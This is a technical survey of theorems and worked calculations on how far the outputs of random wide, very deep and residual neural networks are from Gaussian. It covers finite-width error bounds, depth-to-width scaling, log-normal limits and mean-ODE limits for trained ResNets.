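A distribution can have the same kurtosis as a Gaussian and still be quite different from one, so the theorems use distances that compare whole distributions. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift in the outputs that turns one distribution into the other, and it has the same units as the outputs.

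The main result for a single input comes from Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*. They assume independent Gaussian weights, biases that are Gaussian or zero, a fixed depth, and hidden layers whose widths are all proportional to $n$. The activation function can be almost any in common use, including ReLU and tanh, as long as the limiting variance isn't zero. Under these conditions, both distances between the output and its Gaussian limit are at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$. The exponent can't be improved, because they also prove that each distance is at least $C_0/n$ for some positive $C_0$, even if we compare the output with a Gaussian of exactly the same variance.

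One might have expected an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, because that is how far $A$ typically falls from its mean. The error is smaller because of a cancellation. Networks with a large $A$ have outputs that are too spread out, networks with a small $A$ have outputs that are too concentrated, and to first order these errors cancel in the average over weights. The remaining error is proportional to the variance of $A$. Favaro and colleagues prove an inequality with every constant filled in:

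$$d_{TV}\le \frac{8\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathbb{E}[A]^2}.$$

For one hidden ReLU layer, the right side is $40/n$. At width 1,000 it equals 0.04, so if the Gaussian gives a 30 percent chance that the output lands in some range, the true chance is between 26 and 34 percent. The corresponding Wasserstein bound is 2 percent of the output's standard deviation. This is an explicit bound, the fourth grade of control, and it is informative at ordinary widths. (It is far too coarse for a one-in-a-million output, though.)

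The upper bound is also loose. Correcting the Gaussian density using the excess kurtosis gives a total variation distance of about $0.88/n$, or 0.0009 at width 1,000, so the bound is about 45 times too large. The lower bound is closer. Favaro and colleagues derive it by comparing the average cosine of the output with that of a Gaussian, and for this network at the same width it is about 0.00019, a little over a fifth of the estimated distance.

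With more hidden layers, the same inequality holds if $A$ is the variance of the output conditional on the last hidden layer. Their general theorem guarantees that $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is at most a constant divided by $n$. This gives the rate, but they do not calculate the constant, which can grow with depth.

### Two inputs are much harder than one

For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the convex distance, which is total variation restricted to convex regions. Their estimate of the constant grows as the product of the numbers of inputs and outputs, raised to the power $65/24$, an exponent they describe as an artifact of the proof.

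This bound also has an explicit version, but it is too large to be useful at realistic widths. Consider one hidden ReLU layer and two inputs at right angles, scaled so that each output has variance 1. The inequality, which begins with a factor of 402, then gives a bound of about $12{,}500/\sqrt n$ at width $n$. At width 1,000 this is almost 400, for a distance that cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when the width passes about 157 million.

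There is no sign that real networks behave this badly, and the large number above mostly reflects looseness in the method of proof. Favaro and colleagues conjectured that the true rate for several inputs is $1/n$. According to Balasubramanian and Ross, Celli and Peccati proved this rate in total variation in 2025 if the limiting covariance matrix has full rank, meaning that in the limit no output is an exact linear combination of the others.

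Controlling the whole function at once is harder still. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, bounded the distance over the entire sphere of inputs, but the bound shrinks only about as fast as one over the logarithm of the width $n$. Favaro and colleagues improved this to $n^{-1/8}$ and extended it to deeper networks, though halving the bound still requires a network 256 times as wide.

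### Weights that are not Gaussian

The freezing argument uses Gaussian weights, but some people initialise networks with uniform or two-valued weights. With non-Gaussian weights, the next layer's signals are only approximately Gaussian, even after we freeze everything before them.

The choice of distance also matters more here. Suppose the network has no biases and each weight is independently plus or minus a fixed number with equal probability. The output at a given input can then take only finitely many values. A Gaussian gives those values probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1 at every width, although the Wasserstein distance still goes to zero as the width grows. Gaussian biases remove this problem by smoothing the output distribution.

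Three recent papers give rates for general weights. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, measures how much the output changes when individual weights are replaced with independent copies. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the weights layer by layer with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, and add up the errors. Balasubramanian and Ross need no condition on the limiting covariance matrix, but their rate is much slower. The table gives the rates for $L$ hidden layers of equal width $n$.

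| Result | Weights | Activation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Almost any in common use | $1/n$ for one input, $1/\sqrt n$ for several |
| Celli | Any single distribution with enough finite moments | Bounded slope, including ReLU | $1/\sqrt n$ for one or several inputs |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | Gaussian in the first layer, finite third moments after it | Bounded, with three bounded derivatives, so not ReLU | $1/\sqrt n$ for one input |
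| Balasubramanian and Ross | Independent, with enough finite moments | Bounded slope, including ReLU | Just short of $n^{-(1/6)^L}$ for any finite number of inputs |

The first three rows use total variation and Wasserstein distance for one input, and the first two use convex distance for several inputs. The last row uses Wasserstein distance throughout. Celli and Giovagnini and colleagues obtain these rates for networks with Gaussian biases. Giovagnini and colleagues also bound a stricter Wasserstein distance based on squared differences. Their introduction gives a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ for this distance, but their theorems yield only $n^{-1/8}$ for two or more hidden layers of equal width.

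The exponent in the last row shrinks with depth, from 1/6 with one hidden layer to 1/36 with two and 1/216 with three. At width 1,000 and three hidden layers, $n^{-1/216}$ is 0.97, barely below its value of 1 at width 1. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute the shrinking exponent to a smoothing step that they repeat at every layer. They presume that the best possible rate is closer to $1/\sqrt n$, but caution that this may need extra assumptions.

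Celli gives explicit, computable constants, so the depth can grow with the width. The distance still goes to zero if the depth grows no faster than the cube root of $\log_2 n$, which is very slow growth. The cube root is 2.2 at a width of 1,000 and 2.7 at a width of a million. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a single input, Celli obtains a much better error of order $L/n$, and takes this as evidence that the general condition on depth is stricter than necessary. At width 1,000, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.032, so a total variation bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ is useless if its constant is above 32, because total variation never exceeds 1. Giovagnini and colleagues don't calculate their constant, and Balasubramanian and Ross say that theirs could in principle be extracted from the proof.

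### Independence as a result

In a wide random network, the way the weights were drawn makes some quantities nearly independent, with a known error. In the ReLU example, the signals $z_1$ and $z_2$ entering two neurons of the second hidden layer have zero covariance over the draw of the weights, but they aren't independent, because they share the same random variance $A$. Presuming independence would give an average of 1 for $z_1^2z_2^2$. The correct value is $\mathbb{E}[A^2]=1+5/n$, so the error is exactly $5/n$.

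Outputs at different inputs are another matter. Each is nearly Gaussian, but their covariance need not shrink as the width grows. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when it vanishes with depth. They choose the weights so that signals keep a variance of 1 from layer to layer, and leave out biases. If the signals for two inputs have correlation $k$ in one layer, their correlation in the next is

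$$\mathcal{C}(k)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]}\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}a_m^2\,m!\,k^m.$$

Here $z$ is standard normal, and the $a_m$ are the coefficients of $\phi$ in the Hermite polynomials $1,\ z,\ z^2-1,\dots$, which are uncorrelated. The coefficients in the series are all nonnegative and add up to 1.

The constant term determines whether repeated steps drive the correlation to zero. It equals $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]^2/\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$, which is $1/\pi$ for ReLU, so even uncorrelated signals have a correlation of 0.32 after one step. If the mean of $\phi(z)$ is zero, the constant term disappears. For a nonlinear $\phi$, $\mathcal{C}(k)$ is then smaller than $k$ for every $k$ between 0 and 1, and the correlation falls towards zero with repeated steps. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU makes its mean zero. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, ordinary ReLU gives 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after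 one, two and three steps, and 0.90 after ten. The shifted version gives 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and 0.05 after ten.

Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that, for inputs that are not multiples of one another, the outputs become nearly independent if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard normal. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU doesn't. The infinite-width calculation is exact, but their claim about finite networks is less secure than the theorems above because it relies on an expansion in $1/n$ that drops terms of order $1/n^2$ and assumes that those terms remain small as layers are added. For most activation functions, the depth can also grow only like the logarithm of the width, so the remaining dependence shrinks only as a power of $n$.

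Dunbar and Aaronson wanted such networks for a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which formalizes the idea that an outrageous coincidence should have a reason. As they describe it, whenever a random circuit has a certain extremely unlikely property, there should be a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, and at most 1 percent of random circuits should have an explanation that passes the check. In their version for tanh networks with $n$ outputs, the property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs with entries $\pm1$ makes every output negative.

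But this property doesn't seem to be rare. Any one input makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such inputs is exactly 1. If different inputs behaved independently, about $1/e$, or 37 percent, of random networks would have no such input. All of those networks would need an explanation, which is incompatible with the 1 percent limit. The 37 percent estimate assumes independence across exponentially many inputs, which their theorem doesn't establish, but it suggests that the property needs changing, for example by using more inputs. In the original version for circuits, the expected number of such inputs is $2^n$, so finding none would be a real coincidence.

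### Untrained weights and averages over networks

All these results apply to networks before training. Training adjusts every weight using the same data, so the weights are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, and we can no longer hold the earlier layers fixed and treat the next layer's weights as fresh draws. The lazy regime is a partial exception, because there the network stays close to its linearisation around its initial weights.

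The bounds also concern the average over weights, even for an untrained network. In a network with a single number $x$ as its input, one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, neurons with a positive input weight are active only when $x$ is positive, and the rest only when $x$ is negative. The output is therefore $ax$ for positive $x$ and $b|x|$ for negative $x$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the weights. At $x=1$, the distribution of the output over random networks is within $40/n$ of a Gaussian in total variation. But in about half of all networks, $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, so the output has that sign for every nonzero input. A Gaussian variable takes both signs, so the outputs of such a network as $x$ varies are far from Gaussian, however wide the network is.

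## Deep networks and the ratio of depth to width

At a fixed input, the output of a random ReLU network with 256 neurons per layer is close to Gaussian if the network has four hidden layers, but far from Gaussian if it has 256 hidden layers. This is consistent with the central limit theorems for wide networks, which hold the depth $L$ fixed while the width $n$ grows and allow their constants to grow with $L$. In networks without skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer unchanged), a multiple of $L/n$ has to be small, so the width must be large relative to the depth.

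### How the error compounds

For a ReLU network with no biases and weight variance $2/n$ (He initialisation), we can calculate the kurtosis exactly at any depth. We fix an input and scale it so that the signals entering the first hidden layer have variance 1. Let $q_\ell$ be the variance of the signals entering layer $\ell+1$, with the weights up to layer $\ell$ held fixed. It equals $2/n$ times the squared length of layer $\ell$'s activation vector.

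The signals entering layer $\ell+1$ are then $\sqrt{q_\ell}$ times fresh standard normal variables $g_j$. ReLU lets a positive factor pass straight through, since $\phi(\sqrt{q}\,g)=\sqrt{q}\,\phi(g)$, so

$$q_{\ell+1}=q_\ell\,A_{\ell+1},\qquad A_{\ell+1}=\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(g_j)^2.$$

Each $A$ has the same distribution as the random variance in the one-layer calculation, with mean 1 and variance $5/n$, and the factors from different layers are independent. Every layer therefore leaves the mean of $q$ unchanged and multiplies its second moment by $1+5/n$. Starting from $q_0=1$, we get

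$$\mathbb{E}[q_L]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q_L^2]=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L.$$

Given the hidden layers, the output is Gaussian with variance $q_L$ and fourth moment $3q_L^2$. Its excess kurtosis over the draw of all the weights is therefore

$$3\Big[\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1\Big].$$

With one layer this is $15/n$, as before. The table gives the values at width 256 and two approximations to them. The first keeps only the term proportional to $1/n$, and the second comes from a limit in which depth and width grow together.

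| Hidden layers $L$ | Exact excess kurtosis | First order, $15L/n$ | Limit at fixed $L/n$, $3(e^{5L/n}-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.234 | 0.244 |
| 16 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 7.35 | 3.75 | 7.47 |
| 256 | 421 | 15 | 442 |

Multiplying out the power shows why the first-order estimate fails:

$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L=1+\frac{5L}{n}+\frac{25L(L-1)}{2n^2}+\cdots$$

The term with $1/n^k$ also contains a factor of roughly $L^k$, so this is effectively a series in $5L/n$. It has only $L+1$ terms and their sum is exact, so it never diverges, unlike the quartic integral's series. But with 256 layers the terms grow until the fourth order, and stopping at first order gives 15 instead of 421.

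The presumption of independence becomes less accurate at the same rate. Under it, the average product of the squares of the signals entering two different neurons is 1 at every depth, but the correct value after $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ is $(1+5/n)^L$. At width 256, the correct value is 1.08 after four layers and 141 after 256 layers.

For shallow networks, the calculation also gives an explicit bound. Favaro and colleagues proved that, for one input, the total variation distance to a Gaussian is at most eight times the variance of $q_L$, or $8[(1+5/n)^L-1]$. At width 256, this bound is 0.64 for four hidden layers and exceeds 1 for seven or more. At width 1,000, it stays below 1 for up to 23 layers.

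### The effective theory

Roberts and Yaida (2021) developed a more general approach in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Boris Hanin. They borrow the idea of an effective theory from physics, which is a simplified description that keeps only the details that matter at a chosen accuracy. They write the distribution of a network's output as its infinite-width limit plus corrections proportional to $1/n$, $1/n^2$, and so on, and drop every correction after the first.

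For an untrained network, the first correction in $1/n$ slightly changes the covariances and adds fourth-order cumulants. The sixth-order cumulants are of order $1/n^2$, so they can be ignored at this order. Training at infinite width depends only on the network's output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. At first order in $1/n$, it also depends on the second and third derivatives.

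The ratio $L/n$ appears because each layer adds some non-Gaussianity and passes on what it received. Let $\kappa^{(\ell)}$ be one third of the fourth-order cumulant of a signal in layer $\ell$. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proves that

$$\kappa^{(\ell+1)}=\frac{T}{n}+\chi^2\kappa^{(\ell)}+O\Big(\frac1{n^2}\Big).$$

Here $T$ measures how much the squared activations vary from neuron to neuron, and $\chi$ measures how strongly the layer's outgoing variance responds to a small change in the incoming variance. Both depend on the activation function and initialisation, and may change from layer to layer. If $\chi$ is above 1, the non-Gaussianity grows exponentially with depth. People usually tune the initialisation so that $\chi$ is 1 or approaches it, which physicists call criticality. For ReLU with weight variance $2/n$ and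 signals of variance 1, $\chi=1$ and $T=5$, so the contributions add up to $5L/n$.

Hanin also bounds all the higher cumulants at fixed depth. Those of odd order vanish, and those of order $2k$ are at most of order $1/n^{k-1}$. To leading order in $1/n$, the cumulants of order $2k$ in one layer depend only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the previous layer, a property the equations for turbulence lack. In a wide random network we can therefore solve for the fourth-order cumulants first, then the sixth, and know which power of $1/n$ we are neglecting at each stage. The constants in front of those powers are unknown and depend on the layer, so the result still applies only at fixed depth.

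The activation function determines how small $L/n$ has to be. A linear network with random weights has a factor of $1+2/n$ per layer instead of the $1+5/n$ for ReLU, so its first-order excess kurtosis is $6L/n$. For a deep tanh network tuned to criticality, Hanin's results give about $2L/n$. At a depth-to-width ratio of 0.1, the first-order excess kurtosis is 1.5 for ReLU, 0.6 for the linear network and about 0.2 for tanh.

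Roberts and Yaida classify networks by the ratio $r=L/n$. When $r$ is close to zero, they consider the infinite-width description decent. When $r$ is small but not negligible, they expect the first correction to also describe the trained network accurately. When $r$ is large, they say no effective description exists, because networks with the same architecture differ too much from one random draw to the next. They believe most networks in practical use have ratios small enough for the first-order theory to work well quantitatively.

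The book derives this claim in detail but includes no comparisons with experiments. Roberts and Yaida say that they checked all their formulas numerically but did not publish the plots. Hanin's theorems rigorously establish part of the theory of untrained networks, but he writes that many of the results about training go far beyond what mathematicians can currently prove.

The need to tune the weight and bias variances also limits the theory. In a tanh network with no biases and with weights at their infinite-width critical variance, the $1/n$ correction to a signal's variance, relative to the variance itself, grows in proportion to $L/n$. Multiplying the weight variance by $1+2/(3n)$ removes this growth. But if the biases have a variance of order $1/n$, the relative correction grows like $L^2/n$. The correction then becomes comparable to the variance itself at a depth of about $\sqrt n$,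 which is only 16 layers at width 256. Roberts and Yaida find that as $L$ approaches $n$, such networks need finer and finer adjustments, eventually beyond the precision with which computers store the numbers.

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes the infinite-width limit as an unstable fixed point. The ReLU formula shows this instability, since a network of any finite width moves further from a Gaussian with each layer, and only an infinitely wide one stays Gaussian at every depth.

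### Letting depth and width grow together

For a very deep network, the order in which we take the width and depth to infinity matters. If the width goes to infinity first, the excess kurtosis is zero at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the excess kurtosis becomes infinite. To describe a network with 256 layers of 256 neurons, we need to let the depth $L$ and width $n$ grow together while holding $r=L/n$ fixed.

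The variance $q_L$ is a product of $L$ independent factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln q_L=\ln A_1+\ln A_2+\cdots+\ln A_L.$$

Each $A$ is close to 1, and expanding the logarithm gives each term a mean of about $-5/(2n)$ and a variance of about $5/n$. (The logarithm is minus infinity if every neuron in a layer is off, but at width 256 this happens with probability $2^{-256}$ per layer.) By a central limit theorem over layers instead of neurons, $\ln q_L$ approaches a Gaussian with mean $-5r/2$ and variance $5r$. The variance $q_L$ is therefore approximately log-normal, and the output is a standard normal variable multiplied by the square root of an independent log-normal one.

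Hanin and Nica proved this with error bounds in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If the layers have different widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, the variance of the logarithm is $5\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$, so one layer of width 10 contributes as much as a hundred layers of width 1,000. The weights can have any symmetric distribution, Gaussian or not, with finite moments and no single value of positive probability. The distribution's shape affects the answer only through a small term from the first layer. The theorem also covers the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which is why Hanin and Nica wanted it. Training relies on such derivatives, and in a very deep network they can be far too large or far too small.

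In the log-normal limit at $r=1$, $q_L$ has a mean of 1 but a median of $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08. About 87 percent of networks fall below the mean, and half of the mean comes from the 1.3 percent of networks in which $q_L$ exceeds 12. Half of the fourth moment comes from about four networks in a million. A sample of 10,000 networks would probably include none of these, so it would give an excess kurtosis much smaller than 421. When $L/n$ is of order 1, $q_L$ is no longer self-averaging as it is at small $L/n$, so the average over weights is a poor guide to any single network.

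### Why the new limit restores control

The expansion in $1/n$ at fixed depth starts from a Gaussian and produces the factor $e^{5r}$ one power of $r$ at a time, whereas the limit at fixed ratio includes every power of $r$. That limit leaves out terms such as $L/n^2 = r/n$, which go to zero as the network grows. So $1/n$ is again a small parameter for the error, but the limit is more complicated than the Gaussian.

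For the kurtosis, we can calculate the remaining error. The exact second moment of $q_L$ is $e^{L\ln(1+5/n)}$, and the exponent is about $5r-12.5\,r/n$. With 256 layers of width 256, the second term is 0.05, which accounts for the 5 percent gap between 442 and 421 in the table.

The guarantee for the whole distribution is much weaker. Hanin and Nica measure the error as the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the true probability that $\ln q_L$ falls below the threshold and the Gaussian estimate of that probability. They show that it is at most a constant times $(L/n^2)^{1/5}$, as long as $L/n$ stays within a fixed range that excludes values near zero. For the 256-by-256 network the fifth root is 0.33, and the constant is unknown.

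The bounds on moments also hold only up to a certain order. The formula for the $k$th moment of $q_L$ requires $k(k-1)/2$ to be smaller than the width, so at width 256 it covers the first 23 moments. Roberts and Yaida likewise note that in linear networks of any size, the approximation eventually fails for high enough moments. Even knowing every moment of the limit would not be enough to identify it, because a log-normal distribution is not determined by its moments. A method that tracks cumulants order by order could therefore get all of them right here and still leave the distribution undetermined.

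### Two inputs and the loss of distinctions

The log-normal limit concerns a single input. With several inputs, the tendency of ReLU layers to raise correlations becomes a problem at large depth. Let $\psi$ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the signals for two inputs of the same length. For an activation function with slope $a_+$ on positive numbers and $a_-$ on negative ones, Roberts and Yaida calculate the infinite-width change per layer as

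$$\cos\psi_{\ell+1}=\cos\psi_\ell+\rho\,(\sin\psi_\ell-\psi_\ell\cos\psi_\ell),\qquad \rho=\frac{(a_+-a_-)^2}{\pi(a_+^2+a_-^2)}.$$

For ReLU, $\rho$ is $1/\pi$, and the angle between two inputs at layer $\ell$ eventually shrinks like $3\pi/\ell$. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, their correlation reaches about 0.9994 after 256 layers, so the network responds to them almost identically. If $L$ and $n$ go to infinity together, the random function becomes constant over all inputs of a given length. Hanin suggests avoiding this by considering inputs that get closer together as the network grows, but leaves the details open.

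Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, instead change the activation function, bringing both slopes closer to 1 as the network gets wider. They set $a_\pm=1+c_\pm/\sqrt n$ with $c_\pm$ fixed. Substituting this into the formula for $\rho$ gives approximately $(c_+-c_-)^2/(2\pi n)$. Each layer then raises the correlation by an amount of order $1/n$, which adds up to order $L/n$ over $L$ layers. The finite width also moves the correlation up or down at random by about $1/\sqrt n$ per layer, and these moves accumulate to about $\sqrt{L/n}$. Both effects stay finite as $L$ and $n$ grow with $L/n$ fixed, and in this limit the covariances between inputs follow a stochastic differential equation, which combines steady drift with continual random motion. One can solve this equation numerically without building any networks.

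This limit describes a modified network. An ordinary ReLU has $a_-=0$, which would require $c_-=-16$ at width 256 and a more negative value at larger widths. The modification also reduces the fluctuations at a single input. As the slopes approach each other, the coefficient falls from 5 to 2, its value for a linear network, and the limiting excess kurtosis at $r=1$ falls from 442 to about 19.

For unmodified activation functions outside the ReLU family, such as tanh, Hanin conjectured in 2022 that a limit at fixed $L/n$ exists for a single input. His evidence is that, to leading order, the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants depend on depth and width only through this ratio. Celli recently obtained an error of order $L/n$ for a single input and bounded activation functions with limited slope, even with non-Gaussian weights, provided the variances of the weights and biases lie in a suitable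 range. This error vanishes whenever depth grows more slowly than width.

These results describe random weights, so they do not apply to a trained network even if its ratio of depth to width is small. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on using field theory from physics to interpret AI systems, expresses some hope that the ratio is small enough in practice for one or two corrections to suffice. In the discussion below the essay, however, one of its two authors replies that neither of them would place actual AI systems in this regime. The author's reason is that nearly Gaussian models capture only the correlations in data, and that it is an accident that they can learn MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

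## Very deep residual networks and their finite-depth corrections

The output of a plain random network is far from Gaussian when its depth is comparable to its width. Most deep networks used in practice are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the signal carried by a skip connection. If the corrections are small enough, the ratio of depth to width no longer matters, and the inverse depth $1/L$ becomes a small parameter. Mathematicians have used it to prove an error bound that still holds after training.

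### Adding up small updates

A residual network passes along a list of numbers, its state $h$, and layer $\ell$ updates it as

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\varepsilon\,F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the layer's block, a small network, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the update. The behaviour of very deep networks depends on how quickly $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $L$ grows.

Suppose every layer adds the same small multiple of the state, so that $h_\ell=(1+1/L)\,h_{\ell-1}$. After $L$ layers the state has grown by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$, which approaches $e\approx2.718$ as $L$ increases. The differential equation $dh/ds=h$ gives growth by a factor of $e$ from $s=0$ to $s=1$, where $s=\ell/L$ is the fraction of the layers the signal has passed through. Each layer is one step of Euler's method, which solves the equation in finite steps with an error of order $1/L$. With 100 layers the factor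 is 2.705, about 0.5 percent below $e$.

Suppose the updates point in random directions, independently from layer to layer. They add up like a random walk, so $L$ updates of size $1/L$ move the state by only about $1/\sqrt L$, which vanishes as the network gets deeper, while updates of size $1/\sqrt L$ move it by about 1 at any depth. The limit is therefore an ordinary differential equation at a scale of $1/L$, where only the average update remains, and a stochastic differential equation at a scale of $1/\sqrt L$, where the noise remains too.

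Even the larger scale, $1/\sqrt L$, keeps non-Gaussianity from building up as it does in plain networks. One example is a random linear network of width $n$ with $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+W_\ell h_{\ell-1}/\sqrt L$, where the entries of $W_\ell$ have variance $1/n$. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the state by a random factor whose variance is about $4/(nL)$, so all the layers together contribute about $4/n$, whatever the depth. For 256 layers of width 256 and a fixed starting state, the output's excess kurtosis over the draw of the weights is 0.047, compared with 19 for a linear network of the same shape without skip connections.

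### An error bound for trained networks

Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, works with updates of order $1/L$. The state has $D$ entries, where $D$ is the embedding dimension, and each block has $M$ neurons, where $M$ is the hidden width. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_{j\ell}\;\rho\Big(\frac{u_{j\ell}\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{D}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the activation function. The input weights $u_{j\ell}$ determine what neuron $j$ responds to, and the output weights $v_{j\ell}$ determine what it adds to the state. All of them start as independent draws with mean zero and a standard deviation of order $\sqrt D$. Multiplying the size of $v$ by the prefactor gives the residual scale, $\sqrt D/(LM)$. Chizat argues, partly informally, that this is the largest scale at which training still changes what individual neurons respond to by an amount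 that does not vanish. At larger scales the network drifts towards a lazy regime.

The limit replaces the average over neurons with an expectation:

$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb{E}\Big[v(s)\;\rho\Big(\frac{u(s)\cdot h}{D}\Big)\Big].$$

The random vectors $u(s)$ and $v(s)$ describe the population of neurons at depth $s$. Before training, $v$ has mean zero and is independent of $u$, so the right side is zero and the input passes through unchanged. Training by gradient descent then makes $v$ depend on $u$, and the network begins to transform its input. Chizat calls this limit the Neural Mean ODE.

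Let $N$ be the number of training examples. After $k$ steps of gradient descent, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, the network differs from the limit by at most

$$c_1\Big(\frac1L+\frac{\sqrt D+\ln(N/\delta)}{\sqrt{LM}}\Big).$$

The bound covers the state at every layer for every training input, the backward signals that drive training, and the weights, all as root mean squares. Once we fix the first and last layers, the limit gives a definite state for each input, so the bound describes almost any single trained network. The Gaussian limit theorems for wide networks instead describe an average over weights.

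The $1/L$ term is the discretisation error, which would remain even if nothing were random. Each layer approximates the right side of the differential equation as constant over a step of length $1/L$. The right side changes by order $1/L$ over that step, so each layer contributes an error of order $1/L^2$, and the $L$ layers together contribute an error of order $1/L$.

The other term is the Monte Carlo sampling error from estimating the expectation in each layer with an average over $M$ neurons. The entries of $v$ have size $\sqrt D$, so each layer's estimate is off by about $\sqrt{D/M}$, and its update by $\sqrt{D/M}/L$. Before training, these errors are independent between layers, so the total over $L$ layers is only about $\sqrt L$ times the error of one layer, or $\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{LM}$.

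The sampling error depends on the depth $L$ and hidden width $M$ only through their product, so increasing either by the same factor reduces the error equally. The state barely changes between neighbouring layers, so the neurons in those layers receive nearly the same input and their contributions average out as though they belonged to one wide layer. Earlier proofs needed $M$ to go to infinity with $D$ fixed, but in practical networks $M$ is usually comparable to $D$. In experiments with $D=10$, Chizat found that networks with one neuron per layer still approach the infinitely wide limit as they get deeper.

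Training makes the weights depend on one another, which would invalidate the sampling argument. The proof handles this by giving every neuron a twin that has the same initial weights but is trained in the limit instead of in the network. The twins never influence each other, so they stay independent and the sampling argument applies to them. Chizat then shows, one training step at a time, that the neurons in each layer stay close to their twins on average. This argument is called propagation of chaos, and the proofs for dilute gases also use it.

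### What the bound assumes

The theorem covers a fixed number of full-batch gradient steps from a random start, with bounded learning rates. The training set is finite, and its inputs can be arbitrary as long as their size is bounded once they are embedded in the state. The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh and smoothed versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. The gradient of the loss must also change smoothly.

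The theorem also requires clipping, a cap on certain quantities in the gradient, because without it the estimates get worse at every step. It requires $M$ to be at least proportional to both $D$ and $\ln L$ as well.

The constant $c_1$ depends on the number of steps and the smoothness bounds, and nobody has calculated it, so the result is a rate with unknown constants. It also applies only when the whole bound is below a second unknown constant, because larger errors may compound exponentially from layer to layer. Chizat believes a bound on the average error is impossible in this setting without stronger clipping, because in very rare cases the network explodes.

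The constants were low in one small experiment. Chizat trained tanh networks on 10 random examples for 100 steps, by which point the loss was close to zero, and the error in the output followed $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. Chizat approximated the limit with a network of 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons. One practical problem with using the limit to predict a network's behaviour is that the limit's training still has to be simulated, which here meant training a much larger network.

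### Letting the embedding dimension grow

The Neural Mean ODE still depends on $D$. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, take $D$ to infinity as well and obtain an error of order

$$\frac1L+\frac{\sqrt D}{\sqrt{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

In this limit, the entries of the state behave like independent copies of one random variable, and the output becomes deterministic. A larger $D$ reduces the last term but increases the sampling error, because the same number of neurons has to estimate a longer vector. With the best compromise, the error falls as $P^{-1/6}$, where $P$ is the number of weights, so halving it takes 64 times as many weights.

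A sequel by the same team, *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026), simplifies the limit. For inputs with $d_{\text{in}}$ entries and outputs with $d_{\text{out}}$, the limit is gradient descent on a Neural Mean ODE with Gaussian initial weights and only $d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}$ dimensions. The proof also drops the requirement that $M$ be at least proportional to $D$, so one neuron per layer is enough if the network is sufficiently deep. The team credits GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with finding the complete argument for this step in one prompt.

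The sequel also replaces $1/\sqrt D$ with a term that depends on how the data's variation is spread over different directions. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the predicted error in the state falls only as $D^{-0.325}$, so halving it requires a $D$ about eight times as large. In networks trained for ten steps, Chaintron and colleagues measured exponents of $-0.341$ for the state and $-0.473$ for the output. They suggest that the output error falls faster because, early in training, the output depends on only a few directions in the data.

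### A worked example

Chaintron and colleagues report that in Meta's Llama 3 language models, $M$ is three to four times $D$. A hypothetical network with $D=4{,}096$, $M=16{,}384$ and $L=64$ would have about 8.6 billion weights in its perceptron blocks.

| Term | Value | Ways to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| $1/L$ | 0.016 | Double $L$ |
| $\sqrt D/\sqrt{LM}$ | 0.063 | Quadruple $L$ or $M$ |
| $1/\sqrt D$ | 0.016 | Quadruple $D$ |

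Sampling error dominates. With $M=4D$ it equals $1/(2\sqrt L)$, so widening the network by increasing $D$ and $M$ in proportion doesn't reduce it.

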